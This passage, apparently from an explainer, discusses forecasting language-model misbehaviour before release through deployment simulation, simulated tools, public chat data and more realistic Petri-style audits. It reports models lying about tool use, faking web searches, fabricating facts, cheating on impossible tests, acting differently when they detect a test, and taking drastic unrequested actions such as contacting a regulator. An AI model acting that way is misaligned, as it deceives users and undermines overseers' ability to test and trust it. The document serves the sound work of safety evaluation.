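4. Add any new kinds to the list, write grading instructions for each kind, and freeze them. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

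If the developer changed the grading instructions between steps 4 and 5, a difference between the forecast and measured rates could come from the grader instead of the model. Even if the grader stays the same, it can still be wrong. If it misses a third of all insults, both rates will be too low, though they may agree perfectly.

The new model writes only one reply per conversation, so the forecast leaves out anything that develops in later turns. In preliminary experiments, simulating more turns did not meaningfully improve the results.

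Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. They included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and removed identifying information automatically. They left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic from other companies' software, so their results describe ordinary ChatGPT use. They used a GPT-5 grader to check for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment, and the other nine mostly concern dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a web search.

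### What the forecasts got right

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compares forecast and real rates for 20 categories across three releases, which gives 60 pairs. The correlation is 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where mistaking 1 for 2 counts as much as mistaking 100 for 200. The median error is 1.5-fold, so a typical forecast for a real rate of 10 per 100,000 would be about 15 or 7.

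The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are consistently common or rare across models. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

Predicting the direction of change is a better test, since a forecast of "no change" can't pass it. In the 13 cases where a rate changed by at least 1.5-fold, the simulation got the direction right 12 times (92%) and OpenAI's adversarially chosen Challenging Prompts got it right 7 times (54%). The simulation was right in all five cases where the two methods differed, which would happen one time in 32 if neither method were better. Three of those five cases concern extremism, on which the prompts gave no forecast. Over all 20 categories, the simulation got the direction of these larger changes right 84% of the time.

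Williams and colleagues forecast whether a rate will rise or fall by comparing the new model's simulated rate with the old model's. If the simulator halves both rates, the predicted direction is still right. The method can therefore predict well whether a release will be better or worse and still get the rate itself wrong.

### Where the forecasts failed

The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

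| Behaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

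The first forecast would have been very useful as a warning that lying about tools would triple. The last, for calculator hacking, was too low by a factor of 21. In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The forecast was far below GPT-5.2's rate, and the real rate then more than tripled. Five of the 20 forecasts were off by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low, which is the more dangerous error for a safety test.

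Williams and colleagues had predicted that the simulation would beat the "no change" forecast for GPT-5.4. It did in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). If the two methods were equally good, chance alone would make the simulation do at least this well about two times in three. Common behaviours weigh most in this score, and the simulation's errors on fabricated facts and calculator hacking outweighed its success on lying about tools.

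The simulation beat a forecast of "no change" in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed by at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the 9 where they changed less. Developers can't limit the simulation to behaviours that will change that much, because they don't know before release which ones will. A large forecast change isn't a reliable guide either, as calculator hacking shows.

The history of the forecasts also weakens the evidence. Williams and colleagues registered a first set on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. Those forecasts had no statistically significant advantage over "no change" (p = 0.64) or the adversarial prompts (p = 0.13). After the release, but before looking at the real rates, they made the simulator more realistic and registered new forecasts. After seeing the results, they found errors in the figures for both rival methods, and correcting them made the simulation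 look worse. The simulation's final advantage over the adversarial prompts has a p-value of 0.047, which they decline to call confirmatory.

OpenAI tested its method on its own models with its own graders, and outside researchers cannot repeat the work on the same conversations. The company has an interest in a result that makes its releases look predictable. Williams and colleagues did, however, publish the failures and corrections, so readers can see how much the result depends on them.

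To find the source of the errors, they also had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own real conversations. Because the model and the conversations were the right ones, any remaining gap had to come from the conditions of the replay. This gap explained most of the largest errors, and without it the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The replayed replies had come from different software from the kind that serves ChatGPT, a mismatch OpenAI says it has since fixed. Only forecasts for later models will show whether the fix works.

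A developer can run a similar check before release by replaying the current model. This can expose a poor simulator, but it doesn't provide a reliable way to correct the forecast. In simulation, GPT-5.2 produced harassment in 37.6 of 100,000 replies, but its real rate was 56.0, which suggests that the simulator was missing some. Scaling up GPT-5.4's forecast by the same ratio raises it from 36.5 to 54, much closer to the real rate of 63.4. But the same method makes the forecast for non-violent wrongdoing worse, lowering it from 12.0 to 8.0 when the real rate was 11.4.

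There is less evidence that the audit can find new kinds of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues showed that it would have found calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, before that model's release, but they showed this only afterwards and for one fairly common behaviour. For GPT-5.4, they audited about 700,000 real conversations and found no new kinds of misbehaviour. A behaviour with a rate of 2.86 per 100,000 would occur about 20 times in a sample of that size, and fewer than ten times in only one of 200 such samples. They could therefore rule out new misbehaviour at that rate or above if the audit catches every kind that occurs at least ten times, which they assumed but did not test.

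Many of the graders also read the model's private reasoning, for example to check whether it knew that a claim presented as fact was false. OpenAI acknowledges in its safety report on GPT-6 Astra that the model is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. If models' reasoning becomes less informative, the graders may miss more dishonesty both before and after release, so the forecasts could still look accurate.

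### Simulating the tools

Replaying a conversation is harder when the model uses tools. If the railway's new assistant looks up a booking from last March, the record may have changed since. If it issues a refund, the company pays out real money. An unreleased programming agent could delete files or leak data while being tested for those behaviors.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model invent the tool results. They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex, the company's programming agent. The original agent ran on GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 took its place, and a second copy of GPT-5.4 simulated the tools. They gave the simulator four aids:

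- the original record, so that it can return the same result if the new model makes the same call
- the program code as it stood at the time, in a closed-off environment where it can run harmless commands
- a database of past tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

A judge model then compared the real and simulated continuations of the same task and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

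This result is strong, but it covers only one judge, itself a version of GPT-5.4, and tasks whose code OpenAI could fully restore. A more capable model might still notice differences. The original record also becomes less useful once the new model takes a different path, which is when its behaviour may be most interesting. As a further check, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own tasks and got misbehaviour rates close to the real ones. They forecast that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but don't report whether it did.

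### A public substitute for private conversations

Outside auditors have no access to a developer's conversations, but they can partly replace them with WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations. Its creators gave people free access to ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024 in return for permission to publish their conversations without names. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent private conversations. In 63.9% of comparisons, the WildChat replays correctly showed which of two models would misbehave more in a given category, compared with 50% for guessing.

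Some errors were much larger than the average of 2.44. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), who also worked on the main study, report in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that 95% of WildChat forecasts fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Errors were about 37 times as large in the six categories most closely tied to agents' work, such as claiming to have finished a task, as in the others. About two thirds of the sampled conversations contain at most two user messages, and 3% consist only of a greeting, so the sample offers few opportunities for this kind of failure.

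Auditors usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. When Williams and colleagues hid that reasoning from the grader, the average error in the categories that depend on it rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, a difference that could be due to chance.

Researchers can also use WildChat to compare developers, because everyone has access to the same conversations. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies reply to 10,000 prompts, and a GPT-5.4 judge checked the replies for any misaligned behaviour. Eleven of these models also had published scores from Petri, which uses invented scenarios. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 possible pairs of models in the same order.

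The agreement is surprising, since Petri tests for serious misconduct, while Sheahan and Carroll chose WildChat to represent ordinary use. They suggest that a model's everyday conduct may predict its conduct when the stakes are high, or that Petri's overall score may largely reflect everyday faults, such as giving in too easily. They can't say which explanation is right. If the second is right, the agreement isn't evidence that either test can predict a disaster. The judge may also favour OpenAI's models. Replacing it with o3 hardly changed the order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so this doesn't rule out the bias.

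### Failures too rare to sample

A random sample of real conversations is a poor way to find very rare failures. If each reply has a probability *p* of failing, the chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* independent replies is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, the chance that a sample of 1 million contains it at least once is 1 − (1 − 0.0000001)^1,000,000, or about 10%, so the developer would probably miss it. If the product then handled a hypothetical 100 million conversations a day, this failure would occur about ten times a day.

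| True failure rate | Sample of 200,000 | Sample of 1 million | Sample of 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 86% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 1 in 1 million | 18% | 63% | over 99% |
| 1 in 10 million | 2% | 10% | 63% |

If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a developer needs about 30 million conversations, or three times as many, to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. By the same rule, after 1 million replies without a failure, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 in a million. OpenAI says the rarest failures its own experiments can practically detect occur about once in 200,000 messages.

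Larger samples also produce more false alarms from the grader. If a grader wrongly flags one reply in 100,000, it will raise about ten false alarms in a million replies, while a failure with a rate of 1 in 10 million will appear 0.1 times on average. People would have to check all the flagged replies, and in most samples none would be a real failure.

A developer can do better by replaying the conversations most likely to go wrong and correcting for that selection when estimating the overall failure rate. In an invented example, the railway company has an archive of 5 million conversations, and the caller claims to be an employee in 100 of them. The company replays all 100, and the new assistant pays a forbidden refund in five, or one in a million of all the archived conversations. A random sample of 100 conversations would almost certainly have included no such caller. Williams and colleagues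 suggest this approach for future versions, and OpenAI has since described a method called LASER, which combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to pick out valuable conversations for safety tests.

With the selection, the company doesn't have to generate and grade millions of replies, but it still needs the archive and has to know what to look for. Its estimate also leaves out forbidden refunds to customers outside the selection. Above all, the company can't replay a situation that has never occurred. If the new assistant is the first one able to change bank details, no old conversation will contain a request to redirect somebody else's refund. Fraudsters will also change their approach once they learn what the new assistant can do. The company has to invent tests for such cases.

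### Making invented tests more realistic

Researchers have tried several ways to make invented tests more like real use. In Petri 2.0, an auditor model plays the user and the tools, and a model called the realism filter checks each of its messages. If a message seems implausible, the auditor must rewrite it before the tested model sees it. Anthropic found that the filter lowered evaluation awareness in Claude models by a median of 37.2%, which would turn a rate of 20% into about 13%. When the filter was combined with rewritten scenarios, the drop was 47.3%. According to Meridian Labs' current documentation, the filter is off by default, so evaluators who publish Petri results should state whether they used it.

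As a side effect of the filter and the rewritten scenarios, some models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, apparently because they overlooked opportunities that now came later, among mundane details. A lower rate of misbehaviour in a more realistic test can therefore mean that the model overlooked opportunities to misbehave rather than declining them.

Other researchers measure realism directly. A judge model compares an invented transcript with a real one and picks the one that looks more real. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which it picks the invented one. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave Petri's auditor real system prompts (a product's standing instructions), tool definitions and code to copy from. In programming tasks that tempted the model being tested to cheat on an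 impossible test, the win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the model cheated about as often as before.

The same materials hardly helped when the scenario was a threat to shut the model down. The win rate stayed near zero until Kissane and colleagues rewrote the scenario, which raised it to 15.0%. Adding the materials to the rewritten scenario raised it only to 19.3%. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* reports that more realistic individual prompts did not make whole conversations harder to identify as tests, because their harmful subject and unnatural course were still recognizable.

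Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, used more computation for each of the auditor's moves. The auditor drafts four versions of a move. In each of two rounds, a copy of the tested model criticises every version and the auditor revises it. The copy then picks the version that looks most like real use.

| Tested model | Win rate, standard Petri | Win rate, with revision |
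|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

They also tested Dish, which runs the model inside its real harness, on programming scenarios. Dish raised the win rate from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6 but to no more than 3% for the four other models. Combining the two methods worked best, though GPT-5.5 reached only 9%.

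These win rates aren't comparable with the 49.5% for OpenAI's simulated tools, because the judge in that test compared two continuations of the same real task, while these judges compared an entirely invented conversation with a real one about something else. The measure also depends on the judge and on the real transcripts in the comparison, and *Measuring eval awareness* calls it fragile. Kissane and colleagues found that even real conversations containing harmful requests lost to more ordinary ones, so a realistic test of a harmful request may never reach 50%.

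Revising for realism can also change what a test measures. GPT-5.5 showed less worrying behaviour in the revised tests, but the auditor also strayed further from its instructions. In the original tests, much of that behaviour had been drastic steps nobody had asked for, such as writing to a regulator after the model found evidence of wrongdoing and couldn't reach a human. The revised scenarios no longer created that situation, so the lower score doesn't show that the model would behave better in it. Sonnet 4.6 behaved worse in the revised tests. It had refused the blunter requests in the original scenarios, but it often went along with harm hidden in routine work, even after it had noted the problem while reasoning.

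When Ahlqvist and colleagues spent a similar sum on longer audits with more attempts, they found more misbehaviour, but the conversations were less realistic. Evaluators should therefore spend their budget on more attempts if they want to find faults, and on realistic conversations if they fear that the model behaves well only when it detects a test.

LURE, a method by Ivanov and Africa, combines real and invented material in one test. According to Ahlqvist and colleagues, it replays the record of an agent's real work and adds a test request at the end, which makes the test nearly as realistic as a genuine conversation. The railway company could take a real conversation about a missed connection and add a final message in which the passenger claims to be a member of staff. The conversation history would be genuine, but the message that tests the new assistant would still be invented, and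 a clumsy transition could reveal that.

### Using both kinds of test

OpenAI presents deployment simulation as an addition to adversarial tests, not a replacement. The two answer different questions, so a developer should report their results separately. The railway company could use them together as follows:

1. Replay a random sample of recent conversations with both the current and the new assistant. Check the current assistant's simulated rates against its known real ones before trusting the forecast for the new one.
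2. Write down the forecasts, the "no change" forecast for comparison, and the lowest failure rate that a sample of this size could detect.
3. List the failures that would be unacceptable even once, and the situations that the new assistant's tools make possible for the first time. Invent stress tests for these, starting from real conversations where possible.
4. Treat any serious failure in a stress test as a fault to fix before release, whatever its rate in the test. Then search the archive for similar conversations and replay them to estimate how often the fault would occur in practice.
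5. After release, apply the frozen graders to real conversations and publish the errors in the forecasts. Turn each new kind of failure into both a grader for the next simulation and a stress test.

The company should set its limits for both kinds of test before it sees any results. It might accept up to 20 wrong refunds per 100,000 replies and no payments to impostors in 500 invented attempts. Since OpenAI's largest errors for GPT-5.4 were all underestimates, a forecast of 15 wrong refunds, though under the limit, would be a reason to release the assistant to a few passengers first and measure the real rate.
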